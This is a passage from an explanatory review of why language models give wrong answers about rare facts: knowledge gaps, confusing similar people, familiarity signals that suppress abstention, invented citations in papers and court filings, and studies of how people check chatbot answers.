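| Qwen3-8B | TriviaQA (mostly common facts) | 5 | 56% | 6% |
| Qwen3-8B | PopQA (many rare facts) | 16 | 28% | 19% |

The true answer was often among the leading candidates for common facts but usually much further down for rare ones, which Huang and colleagues attribute to gaps in what the models know. This is compatible with WikiProfile's results for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, because the models Huang and colleagues tested are much smaller. Gemma 3 models with 4 billion and 12 billion parameters had encoded only 43% and 64% of the WikiProfile facts, so models with 7 or 8 billion parameters would probably have large gaps too.

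However, the ranks don't establish that the facts were missing. The models received only the question, without the passage that WikiProfile uses to test encoding, so a stored fact that the model couldn't recall might also rank low. A high rank doesn't prove that the model has stored the answer either. Mistral-7B has a vocabulary of 32,768 tokens, so rank 42 is in the top 0.13%, but a model that has stored nothing about a film could still rank the director's first name that high if the name is common. The two question sets also differ in more than rarity, since trivia enthusiasts wrote one and a program generated the other from templates.

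The study by Huang and colleagues shows that a tester can't find the cause of an error by repeating the question. When the models answered ten times with some randomness, 68% of the confident errors were stable, meaning that the same false answer came back. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai, which showed that it was guessing, but a model that gives the same date every time may also be guessing.

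### Confusing one person with another

A model can also store the relevant facts, recall them when asked directly and still give the wrong answer. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. One question describes a theoretical physicist who gave the Josiah Willard Gibbs Lecture and became a Foreign Member of the Royal Society, but never received the Nobel Prize in Physics. The model must choose between Albert Einstein and Edward Witten. The answer is Witten, because Einstein won the prize.

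The researchers asked in separate conversations whether Einstein had received the prize and whether Witten had. If a model answers both questions correctly but still chooses Einstein, it has failed to use facts it can recall.

GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, each tested with less and more thinking, had error rates from 2.5% to 37.2%. Depending on the model and setting, between 36% and 80% of the errors came on questions where the model had answered both factual checks correctly. When the prompt included profiles of the two scientists, six of the eight combinations of model and setting produced no errors.

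Those percentages probably overstate how often the models knew both facts, because a model can guess the answer to a yes-or-no question. With more thinking, GPT-5.2 made 159 errors after passing both checks, 133 after passing one and 8 after passing neither. If every failed check was a guess with an even chance of being right, the model would have passed about as many checks by luck, and lucky guesses would account for about 125 of the 159 errors. The same calculation for Gemini 3.1 Pro gives only 18 of 74. Gemini helped to write the questions, so its overall error rate may be unusually low, but lucky guesses are a poor explanation for most of its errors. Confusion therefore seems to be a real cause of errors, though it is unclear how common it is.

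Hu and colleagues found that models mixed up scientists less often when the wrong candidate was the more famous of the two, the opposite of what we would expect if models defaulted to the more famous name. They scored fame from the length, page views and external links of each scientist's Wikipedia page. With more thinking, GPT-5.2 was wrong on 8.2% of questions when the wrong candidate was more famous, and on 13.5% when the wrong candidate was not. All the other models and settings showed the same pattern. Errors were also less common when at least one candidate was in the top 1% for fame. GPT-5.2's error rate was 5.1% on those questions and 10.9% on the rest.

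The researchers attribute this to associations that models learn between particular people and particular attributes. Many texts link Einstein with the Nobel Prize, so a model may favor Einstein when a question mentions the prize, even if the question asks about someone who never won it. On this account, the error depends on how strongly the model links a name with that one attribute, rather than how famous the name is overall. A model might likewise give the mayor's birthday for the deputy mayor because local texts often mention the mayor alongside the town. Hu and colleagues couldn't see the models' training data, so they didn't measure how often any name and attribute appear together.

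Fame may reduce errors because a model knows more about a famous candidate and can rule that person out. The study has another result that fits this idea: when models failed only one of the two checks, they made more errors if it was the check about the wrong candidate. GPT-5.2 with more thinking had an error rate of 46% when it failed only that check and 32% when it failed only the check about the right candidate. To avoid confusing the deputy mayor with the mayor, a model may also need to know the mayor's birthday.

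So rarity probably makes confusion worse, as it does storage and recall. But all of these scientists have Wikipedia pages, and the models had only two names to choose from, so the study doesn't show how often confusion causes errors when people ask open questions about obscure subjects.

### Why a half-known name may be riskier than an unknown one

Whatever the cause of the error, abstaining does less damage than giving a wrong answer. Some models have internal signals that help determine whether they abstain, but these signals respond to the name in the question, which may be familiar even when the fact is not.

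Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for such signals in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time.

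Some features were active almost only for known names and others almost only for unknown ones, across all four types of subject. In Gemma 2 2B, for example, one feature responded to "Michael Jordan" and another to the misspelled "Michael Joordan". The clearest features were in the middle layers of the network, well before the model produced its answer.

The researchers then changed these features to see whether they affected the answers. When they strengthened the "unknown" feature in Gemma 2 2B, the model abstained on nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names and even declined to answer a question about a well-known basketball player. Strengthening the "known" feature led the model to make up an answer about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, but on average it reduced abstention only slightly. The effects were similar but weaker in the larger Gemma 2 9B and in Llama 3.1 8B.

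The features also affected how the model looks up facts. Certain parts of the network, called attention heads, normally carry information from the name to the place where the answer begins, and strengthening the "unknown" feature made them attend less to the name. Ferrando and colleagues found the features with tools trained on the pretrained model, yet the same features controlled abstention after post-training. Pretraining seems to produce features that distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones, and post-training seems to make the model use them to determine when to abstain.

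Anthropic found a related mechanism in Claude. Its *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) explains that Claude learns its own strategies during training, so its developers cannot simply look up how it reaches an answer. According to VentureBeat, which quoted the research, Claude has a default circuit for declining to answer, and features that respond to things it has learned about switch that circuit off. A hallucination can occur when Claude recognizes a name but lacks the fact requested, because the name switches off the default and nothing else stops the model from inventing an answer.

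If this account is right, a model could be more likely to make up an answer about Einstein's landlord than about an unknown deputy mayor. Einstein's name is familiar enough to stop the model from declining to answer, which it may still do when asked about the deputy mayor.

There is little direct evidence for this. Ferrando and colleagues discarded the names that fell between known and unknown. Huang and colleagues found that confident errors in post-trained models peaked among subjects with between 10 and 10,000 monthly page views, rather than among the most obscure. That fits the idea, but the range includes both nearly unknown and fairly well-known subjects.

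Without any intervention, Gemma 2 2B often answered questions about unfamiliar names, and it tended to say yes when the researchers asked if it was sure it knew them. A model is also more likely to have encoded a fact about a familiar name, so people asking about famous subjects may still get fewer wrong answers overall. To test the idea properly, researchers would need to find facts that a model has not encoded and compare how often it abstains for familiar and unfamiliar names.

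## Citations, figures and other exact details

A model may correctly identify Robin Williams as an actor and still get his birthplace wrong. This kind of error is harder to catch than an answer about the wrong person, because most of the answer is true. Dates, figures and references are especially prone to such errors, since a nearly correct one is still wrong.

### Right subject, wrong detail

*KGHaluBench* measured these two kinds of failure separately in 25 models. One sample prompt asks for an overview of Robin Williams in about 200 words, including his occupation, birthplace and children. A program compared each response with a description of the subject from Wikipedia. If the two were similar enough, the program then checked the three requested details against Wikidata.

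| Failure | Denominator | Models with 8–32 billion parameters | Larger commercial models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response doesn't match the subject | Responses that did not abstain | 54.75% | 11.91% |
| Detail wrong or missing | Details requested in responses that passed the first check | About 52% | About 27% |

The larger models failed to recognize the subject 78% less often than the smaller ones, but they made errors of detail only about 50% less often. About 41% of the larger models' responses had all three details right, about 40% had one wrong, and 19% had two or three wrong.

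The larger models' advantage on details would probably have been greater if all the models had answered about the same subjects. A small model reaches the second check only on subjects it recognizes, which are likely to be the better-known ones. A larger model also reaches it on obscure subjects, whose details are harder to get right.

The check counts a missing detail as an error, so the 27% is also not a hallucination rate. A model that leaves out Williams's children gets the same mark as one that invents a child. The automatic checks agreed with human judges 79% of the time on the subject and 88% on the details.

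### Dates, relations, quantities and places

Some kinds of detail cause more errors than others. In *FactNet*, Shen, Lai and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5-72B about 2,000 Wikidata facts. In English, GPT-4o answered 22.4% of the questions incorrectly and Qwen 27.8%. Each model abstained on fewer than 3%, so excluding abstentions would hardly change the rates.

Shen and colleagues found that GPT-4o, answering in English, was wrong on 34.2% of questions about dates, 31.7% about relations (who married whom, for example), 16.5% about quantities and 12.8% about places. If the 2,000 questions were spread evenly over these four kinds of fact and three groups of languages, each rate would be based on about 170 questions. Chance could then easily explain the difference between dates and relations, but not the difference between dates and quantities.

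Places may be easier partly because a model can often guess them from a name, which doesn't work for dates. The reason quantities did better than dates is less clear, since both can take many values. Scoring may matter, because a scorer can accept a rounded population but not a rounded birthday. The dates may also be rarer in text, as an official's wedding date may appear in fewer texts than a city's population. Shen and colleagues didn't sort the facts by rarity, so their results can't separate these explanations.

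The overall error rate rose to 44.1% for GPT-4o and 48.3% for Qwen in the group of languages with the least coverage. This is consistent with models doing worse on facts that few texts in a language record, though they may also be less fluent in those languages. Both models date from 2024, so the pattern is more useful today than the exact rates.

### References on well-known and less-known topics

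A reference to a journal article gives the authors, year, title, journal, volume, issue, pages and usually a DOI, a code that links to the article online. If a model had an independent 95% chance of getting each of these eight details right, it would produce a perfect reference only 66% of the time.

Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short papers on 42 topics and checked all 636 references. GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its references, and GPT-4 invented 18%.

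In November 2025, news outlets reported on a study of ChatGPT's made-up references. In that study, *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for literature reviews on three mental disorders, chosen to vary in how well known they are. Major depressive disorder is widely known and heavily researched, binge eating disorder less so, and body dysmorphic disorder, a preoccupation with imagined flaws in one's appearance, least of all. For each disorder, the model wrote one general review and one on digital treatments. The researchers searched for every reference in several databases and, if they couldn't find it there, in the journal issue where it should have appeared.

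| Disorder | Invented, general review | Invented, digital treatments | Invented, both | Real and free of errors, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major depressive | 1 of 35 (3%) | 3 of 33 (9%) | 4 of 68 (6%) | 41 of 68 (60%) |
| Binge eating | 6 of 36 (17%) | 11 of 24 (46%) | 17 of 60 (28%) | 26 of 60 (43%) |
| Body dysmorphic | 10 of 31 (32%) | 4 of 17 (24%) | 14 of 48 (29%) | 10 of 48 (21%) |

GPT-4o invented references nearly five times as often for the two less-known disorders as for depression. This fits the idea that rarity matters, but the evidence is weaker than the count of 176 references suggests, because they came from only six texts, each generated once. A second binge eating review might have contained far more or far fewer invented references. The pattern is also uneven. Research on digital treatments for body dysmorphic disorder is the scarcest of all, but the model invented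 fewer references on that topic than in its general review of the disorder.

Among the 141 references to real works, the model got the authors wrong in 15% and the title in 16%, but the volume or pages in about 30% and the DOI in 38%. Writers often mention a paper's authors and title in running text, while the volume and DOI appear mostly in reference lists and databases. Of the real references, 55% had no errors, compared with the roughly 10% expected if errors in the eight details had been independent, so the model tended to get a whole reference right or several parts of it wrong.

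The model gave DOIs for 33 of the 35 invented references, and 21 of those DOIs led to real but unrelated articles, so a working link did not mean that a reference was real.

Newer models still invent references when they can't search. In March 2026, Seifi and Seyfi (*Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, 2026) asked three chatbots for references on ten topics in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with brain injuries and strokes. GPT-5.3 invented 27% of its 100 references, Grok-4 invented 50% and the older DeepSeek-V3 invented 8%. The prompt asked for exactly ten references per topic, all from 2020 or later, and told the models not to make any up. A model that could recall only six suitable papers on a topic had to break one of these instructions. The rates therefore depend partly on which instruction each model broke and partly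 on how many papers it could recall.

### Invented references in published papers

Authors can delete a bad reference before they publish, so these experiments don't show how many reach readers. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for invented references among the 111 million in 2.5 million papers. (A different team made WildHallucinations.) The papers, dated January 2020 to August 2025, came from the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, and from a random 10% of recent articles in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journals.

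*Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild* sets out how the researchers looked for each work:

1. They extracted the title from each reference and dropped references that had none, about 18% of the total.
2. They searched for the title in two large databases of scholarly work, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, allowing for small differences in spelling. This matched 95.1% of the references.
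3. They used GPT-4o-mini to remove references to news articles, government reports and other non-academic works, and to correct titles that the software had extracted badly. After another search, 1.54% remained unmatched.
4. They looked for the rest in Google Scholar. They accepted a reference if Google Scholar listed the work itself, or if at least three other works had cited it.

A reference that fails all these steps may still point to a real article, perhaps in a small foreign-language journal. The researchers therefore estimated an overall rate of hallucination instead of classifying individual references as invented. They measured the share of unmatched references before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and treated any later excess as hallucination, after adjusting for changes in which journals people cited. For example, if 0.3% of references were unmatched before the release and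 0.7% afterward, the estimate would be 0.4%.

By August 2025, the estimated share of invented references was 0.39% on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. That comes to about 12,700 invented references in one month. The estimate for all of 2025 is 146,932, but it is less precise than it looks because the last four months are projected from an exponential curve and nearly two-thirds of the August total comes from scaling up the PubMed Central sample.

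The total is more likely to be too low than too high, because the method misses references that attach the wrong authors to a real title and counts an invented work as real if three papers have cited it. To check the estimate, students searched by hand for 100 unmatched references from each of the four collections. The share they judged invented agreed with the statistical estimate in every collection.

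These percentages are much lower than the experimental ones because they are calculated over all references, most of which probably did not come from a chatbot. If chatbots had supplied 5% of arXiv's references, an overall rate of 0.39% would mean that about 8% of the chatbots' references were invented.

Invented references are most common in the social sciences and computer science, and in papers whose wording suggests that a model helped to write them. They are also more common in papers by one author or a small team. On arXiv, last-named authors on papers with invented references had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than those on comparable papers. In PubMed Central, they had published 27% fewer. Newer researchers may use chatbots more, and they also know less of the literature, so they may be less likely to notice that a cited paper doesn't exist.

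The increase is spread across many papers rather than concentrated among a few careless authors. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to 10% of the references were unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half were unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. The typical affected paper has one or two invented references in a mostly sound list. Zhao and colleagues compared fields and authors but not how much others had written about each paper's topic, so the audit can't show whether invented references are more common in papers on obscure topics.

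### Why invented references carry famous names

Zhao and colleagues also searched Semantic Scholar for each author named in the invented and genuine references, and counted the person as real if someone with that name had written about a similar subject. Authors in invented references were 22% less likely to match anyone than authors in genuine ones. Those who did match had 69% more publications and 58% more citations than authors in comparable genuine references.

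This suggests that a model fills a gap by writing the reference piece by piece, favoring whatever usually appears in each position. In a reference about bee navigation, the most likely names are those of people who have published a lot on bees, and the most likely title uses the field's standard vocabulary. Each piece can be plausible, or even true of some other paper, although no paper combines them all. The simple film models described earlier made the same kind of error when they joined parts of two true records.

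In one example from a feature in *Nature* (2026), the researcher Guillaume Cabanac came across a reference to his own work with a title similar to that of a preprint he had posted in 2021. He had never formally published the preprint, but the reference listed *Nature* as the journal and gave a DOI that didn't lead to it. If a model wrote the reference, as Cabanac suspected, it used a real author and roughly the right title, and filled in the missing journal with one of the most famous in the world.

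Invented references also tend to list too few authors. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), an audit of 69,557 references from ten models, invented references averaged 1.81 authors. Zhao and colleagues also found fewer authors on invented references than on genuine ones. A model may associate a topic with its leading researcher but not with the doctoral student who was third author on one paper.

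The famous names may have other explanations. Authors may delete suggested references to people they have never heard of and keep those to well-known experts, which would make the published references more skewed than the models' original suggestions. Common names could also distort the comparison. An invented "Wei Zhang" may match several real people, whose papers together look like the output of one very productive scholar. The researchers reduced this problem by counting only papers on similar subjects, and they treated genuine references the same way. Some distortion would remain, however, if models invent common names especially often.

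Models may favor prominent authors in real references as well as invented ones. The genuine references in affected papers also leaned towards prominent scholars, and *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) cites earlier research in which models favored highly cited papers more strongly than people do. This would mean that models draw on famous names whether or not they can recall a suitable paper. Even then, an error about a little-known paper would tend to look like a reference to a well-known author.

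Models rarely include such references unless asked. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, none of 3,030 responses to prompts that didn't ask for references included a formal one. The risk arises when a user asks for one, as with the deputy mayor's birthday. The singleton bound may not apply to references to much-cited papers, because many texts repeat them, but a reference to a rarely cited paper is still a rare fact.

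### Errors about court cases

Court decisions offer another way to compare common and rare facts, because a few are famous and most are obscure. In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl and colleagues (2024) drew 5,000 cases from each of three levels of US federal courts: the Supreme Court, the courts of appeals and the district courts. They asked four models that are now obsolete (GPT-4, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Llama 2) up to 14 kinds of question about each case, such as who wrote the opinion and what the court decided.

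The models made fewer errors on Supreme Court cases than on district court cases, and fewer on prominent cases than on obscure ones. Both results fit the idea that rarity causes errors, but the difference between courts is partly due to some answers being easier to guess. One question asked which court had decided a case, and the prompt included a citation that revealed the level of the court. For Supreme Court cases, this left only one possible answer. Random guessing would be right 1 time in 13 for the courts of appeals and 1 time in 94 for the district courts. Comparing prominent and obscure cases from the same level of court removes most of this problem.

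Dahl and colleagues asked models whether each court case existed. All the cases in the main test did, so a model that always said yes would have scored perfectly on that question. For questions without a recorded answer, such as a case's central holding, they asked twice and counted a hallucination if the answers contradicted each other. This method gives only a minimum hallucination rate, because a model can repeat the same false answer.

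Lawyers and people representing themselves have filed documents citing cases that don't exist. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about such filings. It had 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people without a lawyer, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

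Charlotin's count has been falling, from 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. He mainly credits better models and tools, and he told Robert that there aren't that many cases, all things considered. The decline could also mean that more lawyers are checking their citations, or that judges no longer bother to write about invented ones. The latest figures may still rise as he finds more decisions.

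None of these numbers is a hallucination rate, since nobody knows how many filings used AI. Charlotin notes that the *AI Hallucination Cases* database doesn't cover all fake citations. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, describes a British collection that reached 100 entries in October 2026, some of them only suspected. People without a lawyer account for 64% of those entries and lawyers for 18%, but Lee warns that this doesn't show which group makes errors more often. The counts also don't show whether AI is worse on obscure points of law, because an invented case can't be classed as common or rare.

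### Why the known errors are mostly citations

References and court cases dominate the public record of AI errors partly because anyone can look them up. Hicks describes a free tool that shows whether a cited case exists. Other legal errors take more work to find. Someone has to read a real case carefully to discover that it doesn't support the point a lawyer cites it for, and it takes a lawyer who knows the client and their case to discover that a brief has dropped a strong argument.

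The number of known errors of any kind is the total number of that kind multiplied by the chance that somebody finds each one. Suppose a set of legal briefs contains 100 invented cases and 1,000 misdescribed real ones. If readers find 90% of the invented cases and 5% of the misdescribed ones, they will find 90 invented cases and 50 misdescribed ones. Invented cases will make up 64% of the known errors but only 9% of all errors.

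Trends can mislead in the same way. If better tools halved the number of invented cases and changed nothing else, the known errors in this example would fall by 32%, from 140 to 95. The actual number of errors would fall by less than 5%, from 1,100 to 1,050. The decline in Charlotin's count therefore suggests that fewer authorities are being invented, but it is weak evidence about other errors in legal filings. Zhao and colleagues believe that real references that don't support the claims they are cited for are more common than invented ones and harder to detect.

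Even errors that are easy to look up often survive because nobody checks them. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 79% of the invented references submitted to arXiv passed its moderators, who don't routinely check reference lists. They also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references through to journal publication, and estimate that 85% of the invented references were still in the published versions. Looking up references is also becoming less reliable, because Google Scholar has a growing number of entries that are there only because other papers cite the works.

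Zhao and colleagues argue that such errors are probably more common in government reports, clinical notes and journalism, where there is no index of claims to search. They have a strong case that fewer errors get caught there, but that doesn't mean models make more of them. Models may invent references more often than they misstate the ordinary claims in a policy memo, because a reference requires up to eight exact details at once. The error rate for references could overestimate or underestimate the rate for claims that are hard to check. To find out, a tester would have to pick claims at random from such documents and check every one, including those that take a day in an archive.

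## Who asks about rare facts and who checks the answers

Few people would spend a day in an archive to check one answer from a chatbot. How much that matters depends on what people ask and on how many errors they catch by easier means. Researchers have studied what people ask chatbots, but have hardly looked at how rare the requested facts are. They have better evidence about how people check answers, some of it from software that logs what users do.

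### What people ask chatbots

In *WildSEEK*, Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026) trained programs to classify more than 1.8 million messages that people sent to chatbots. On average, 40% of the messages asked for information. Of those requests, 60% were analytical, meaning that a good answer takes comparison, advice or judgment. The other 40%, or roughly 16% of all messages, were factoid questions, which a single source can answer.

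These shares depend heavily on whose messages the researchers collected. Requests for information made up 42% to 74% of messages in three of the four collections, but in the fourth, WildChat, 56% of messages asked the chatbot to write or rework text. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) classifies 20% of Australian WildChat conversations as "seeking information", though it counts practical guidance, another 15%, as a separate category.

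Neither study measured rarity. Ceron and colleagues give "What is the capital of France?" as an example of a factoid question, and a question about a deputy mayor's birthday would fall into the same category. They also found that more than a third of the requests concerned sensitive areas such as health, money and law. Errors in these areas can do harm, but the facts need not be rare. For example, one person asked whether someone allergic to azithromycin can take amoxicillin, and both are very common antibiotics.

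The best sign that people ask about obscure subjects comes from the WildHallucinations test. Zhao and colleagues took names from real chatbot conversations and found that 52% had no Wikipedia page. But they counted each name once, however many people had mentioned it. If 1,000 people ask about Nigeria and one asks about a driving school with no Wikipedia page, half of the names lack a page, but only about 0.1% of the questions are about a name without one. Some users may also have mentioned a name without asking about it, for example in a text they wanted the chatbot to edit.

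*Neural Generation Meets Real People* (2020) describes a social chatbot, older than ChatGPT, that could discuss anything with a Wikipedia page. In 8% of conversations, users brought up a subject with fewer than 2,000 page views. Conversations covered 7.5 subjects on average, so these obscure ones may have been as little as 1% of all subjects discussed. Users gave higher ratings to conversations that included a fairly rare subject (3.88 against 3.64), but this may only be because people who enjoyed the chat talked for longer and so covered more subjects. The higher ratings also don't show that users needed facts about the rare subjects.

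People tend to ask about things they know little about. *Speaking the Right Language* (2025) rated the expertise of the user and the model in 25,033 conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, and rated the user as less expert in 80% of them. Such users would often struggle to judge the answer. But beginners usually ask questions that many textbooks answer, while specialists are more likely to ask about things that few texts record. Conversations with inexperienced users may therefore involve fewer rare facts than average.

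It is plausible that people most need help with rare facts, but these studies neither support nor refute this because none of them examines how need varies with rarity. To test it, researchers could take a random sample of real questions, count the documents that state each answer, and ask the users what they did with the answer and where else they could have found it.

### What people say about checking

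For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 US adults who used a chatbot at least once a month. Of these, 947 said they sometimes checked answers, 39 said they never did, and 14 said they always did. The questionnaire asked how often people took each of seven steps, such as searching online or reading the chatbot's sources, so the 947 probably include people who take only one of these steps, and rarely.

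The most common reasons for checking were to be sure of the facts for oneself (58.5%) and to be sure before passing them on (52.2%). High stakes came fourth, at 38.9%. Unfamiliarity with the subject wasn't on the list of reasons, so we can't tell from the survey whether it makes people take more care. Most users evidently catch some errors, since 81% said they had received a false answer in the past month, but that figure can't reflect errors they missed.

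Other surveys found much more regular checking. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) surveyed 192 people, most of them living in Germany and Switzerland. Of these, 38% said they always check, 51% said they check selectively and 11% said they never do. *Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026) surveyed 153 people, most of them students and frequent chatbot users, and 67% agreed that they double-check information before acting on it. When asked what they always verify, 68% chose facts and 52% chose numbers.

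Errors about rare facts would be much less worrying if people really checked that often, but they may not. Ryser and colleagues noticed that some participants who claimed to verify everything also relied uncritically on the chatbot's summaries. They also cite a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying it. The share who say they always check ranges from 1.4% in the US survey to 38% in the German-speaking one. Part of that gap must come from how the researchers asked and whom they recruited.

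### What people do when software records it

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, directly recorded whether people checked a chatbot's answers. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and showed them the chatbot's answer to each, which was wrong half of the time. A browser extension logged the pages they visited. Most people visited ordinary websites either for every question (82 people) or for none (63).

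People visited websites less if they trusted chatbots in general, and more if they thought a question was hard for a chatbot. There was no detectable difference in how often they checked right and wrong answers.

Pyae found no association between trust and checking. The logged data are better evidence on this point because they don't depend on people's memory of their habits. But ordinary users probably check less than the participants in the logged data, who had all agreed to install tracking software and had a web search button with every question.

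Checking also helped little. People who visited more websites were no more accurate, perhaps because Yazan and colleagues had deliberately chosen questions on which sources conflict. One question was which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil. The researchers' answer was Colombia. The chatbot wrongly answered Venezuela, but a Wikipedia page ranks Venezuela higher than Colombia, so anyone who checked there would have found support for the error.

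People who tended to consult other AI tools got more answers right, but they did no better on the questions where they consulted these tools more than usual. The habit may be more common among people who are good at such questions.

### How the form of a message changes belief and checking

Warren and colleagues also ran an experiment with 5,151 people, each of whom saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about snake plant care, a school physics problem or the dose of labetalol, a blood pressure drug. Some answers were right and others wrong, and most versions added an indication of confidence, source icons or both. Participants rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5.

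Right answers scored 3.78 on average and wrong ones 3.63, a small gap given that the wrong starting dose of labetalol was five times the right one. In the survey, 95% of users were at least somewhat confident that they could judge a chatbot's accuracy.

The confidence messages affected people's accuracy ratings about as much as whether the answers were correct. People rated answers at 3.77 when the message expressed high confidence and 3.62 when it expressed low confidence. The researchers found no interaction between confidence and correctness. If the two effects add up, a wrong answer with a high-confidence message would be rated about as accurate as a right answer with a low-confidence one, at roughly 3.7 each.

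Source icons produced slightly more initial trust than confidence percentages did, but the differences in trust between message types disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right. Someone who asks for the deputy mayor's birthday may never learn whether the answer was right, so their initial trust may last.

The participants couldn't look anything up, and nothing depended on their ratings, so this experiment measured first impressions rather than checking. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) recorded how people checked answers in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*. They gave 192 people without medical jobs eight hard yes-or-no questions about medicine, each with an AI answer. Four of the answers were wrong. Participants could click on the links in the answer or search the web.

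Without any message about uncertainty, people clicked on a link for 56% of the questions and searched the web for 34%. People who saw a diagram that split the AI's reasoning into steps, with an uncertainty score for each, clicked on a link for 32% and searched for 25%, although they were also less confident in their own answers. Highlighting the most uncertain words in the AI's answer had no significant effect on checking, but it raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. A single uncertainty score for the whole answer had no significant effect on checking or agreement.

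Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the step-by-step diagram in place of outside checking. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight people, one of whom similarly took high confidence to mean that the chatbot had already double-checked its answer. A message that developers add as a warning can therefore reassure people instead.

When Yazan and colleagues gave the chatbot a warm style with emojis, people agreed with its wrong answers more often, but they didn't check any less.

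### Whether people check more on unfamiliar subjects

One participant in the survey by Ryser and colleagues checks an answer only if it seems wrong or unclear. They would catch "Lyon" but not a false birthday for the deputy mayor, because no date looks odd to someone who has never heard of the person. Another participant is more likely to check an answer the less they can judge it from their own knowledge. Rare facts will get the most scrutiny if most people resemble the second participant, but errors about them will usually go unnoticed if most resemble the first.

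In a survey by Warren and colleagues, people rated how much they agreed that they don't fact-check unless something seems obviously false. The average was 3.12 on a five-point scale, which is close to neutral, so the survey doesn't settle whether this habit is more common than checking more often.

Yazan and colleagues asked participants how familiar they were with the topic of each question. Familiarity had no significant effect on whether people visited websites, but it made them more likely to agree with the chatbot, so they did better when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong. One question asked which animals other than primates were the first to recognize themselves in a mirror. The answer is bottlenose dolphins, in 2001. The chatbot answered elephants, and a 2006 study of Asian elephants is more famous than the dolphin one. Someone who vaguely remembered the elephant study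 would have felt familiar with the topic and accepted the error.

This result counts against the idea that people miss errors mainly on subjects they don't know, but it is only a correlation. Participants rated their familiarity after seeing the chatbot's answer, and a plausible answer may make a topic feel familiar. People can also feel familiar with a topic without knowing the fact in question.

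Two other studies suggest that real knowledge of a subject helps people notice errors. In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026), computer engineering students described hallucinations they had come across. Most were in computing and related fields, and about a quarter of the comments concerned general information or unfamiliar topics. This is consistent with people noticing errors mainly in fields they know, but the students probably also used chatbots mostly for their courses, which could also explain the pattern.

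*Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (2025) observed people taking a test with an AI assistant. Novices asked more questions and turned to the assistant when they were unsure, while experts mainly used it to check their own answers. An expert who already has an answer will notice if the assistant gives a different one, but a novice has nothing to compare it with.

None of these studies varied what the participants knew. A researcher could do so by teaching a random half of the participants about an obscure subject, without revealing the test answers. Both halves would then see the same right and wrong answers from a chatbot while software logged what they looked up. If the untaught half checked more often, that would support the second participant's account. The share of errors each half caught would show whether the extra checking was enough.

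### Three reasons an error goes unnoticed

A reader who doesn't spot an error from memory can miss it because they don't try to check, lack the skill to check well, or have no source to check against.

**Not trying** is the easiest to observe. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, 63 people visited no ordinary websites, though some of them may have consulted another AI tool. One interviewee told Warren and colleagues that they would skip the sources when in a rush, and some participants in the medical experiment trusted the AI.

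People who try to check answers can still fail because they **lack the skill**. When the AI was wrong and gave no message about uncertainty, participants in the medical experiment answered correctly only about half of the time, no better than chance. In the study by Villavicencio and colleagues, one participant reported verifying the answers carefully and feeling very confident, but scored 50%. Skill also seems to be separate from effort. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people who knew more about AI and chatbots checked no more often than others, but they got more answers right when the chatbot was wrong.

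**Having no source** is the problem most specific to rare facts, and these experiments reveal little about it because nearly all of their questions had published answers. Zhao and colleagues dropped some names from WildHallucinations because they had no usable web page. A user who asked about one of those names could be diligent and skilled and still have nothing to check the answer against. References are an exception because anyone can look them up.

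These obstacles come one after another, so the chance of catching an error is the product of the chances of getting past each. The percentages below are invented, and each is a share of the readers who got past the obstacle in the row above.

| Step | Common fact | Rare fact |
|---|---|---|
| Reader tries to check | 30% | 60% |
| Reader finds a source that gives the fact | 95% | 40% |
| Reader uses the source correctly | 90% | 70% |
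| Reader catches the error | 26% | 17% |

In this example, people check rare facts twice as often as common ones but catch fewer of the errors. Asking people how often they check measures only the first row. A warning next to the answer also mainly affects that row, and it doesn't help if the obituary needed to check a fact isn't online.

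## Weighting errors by use, detection and harm

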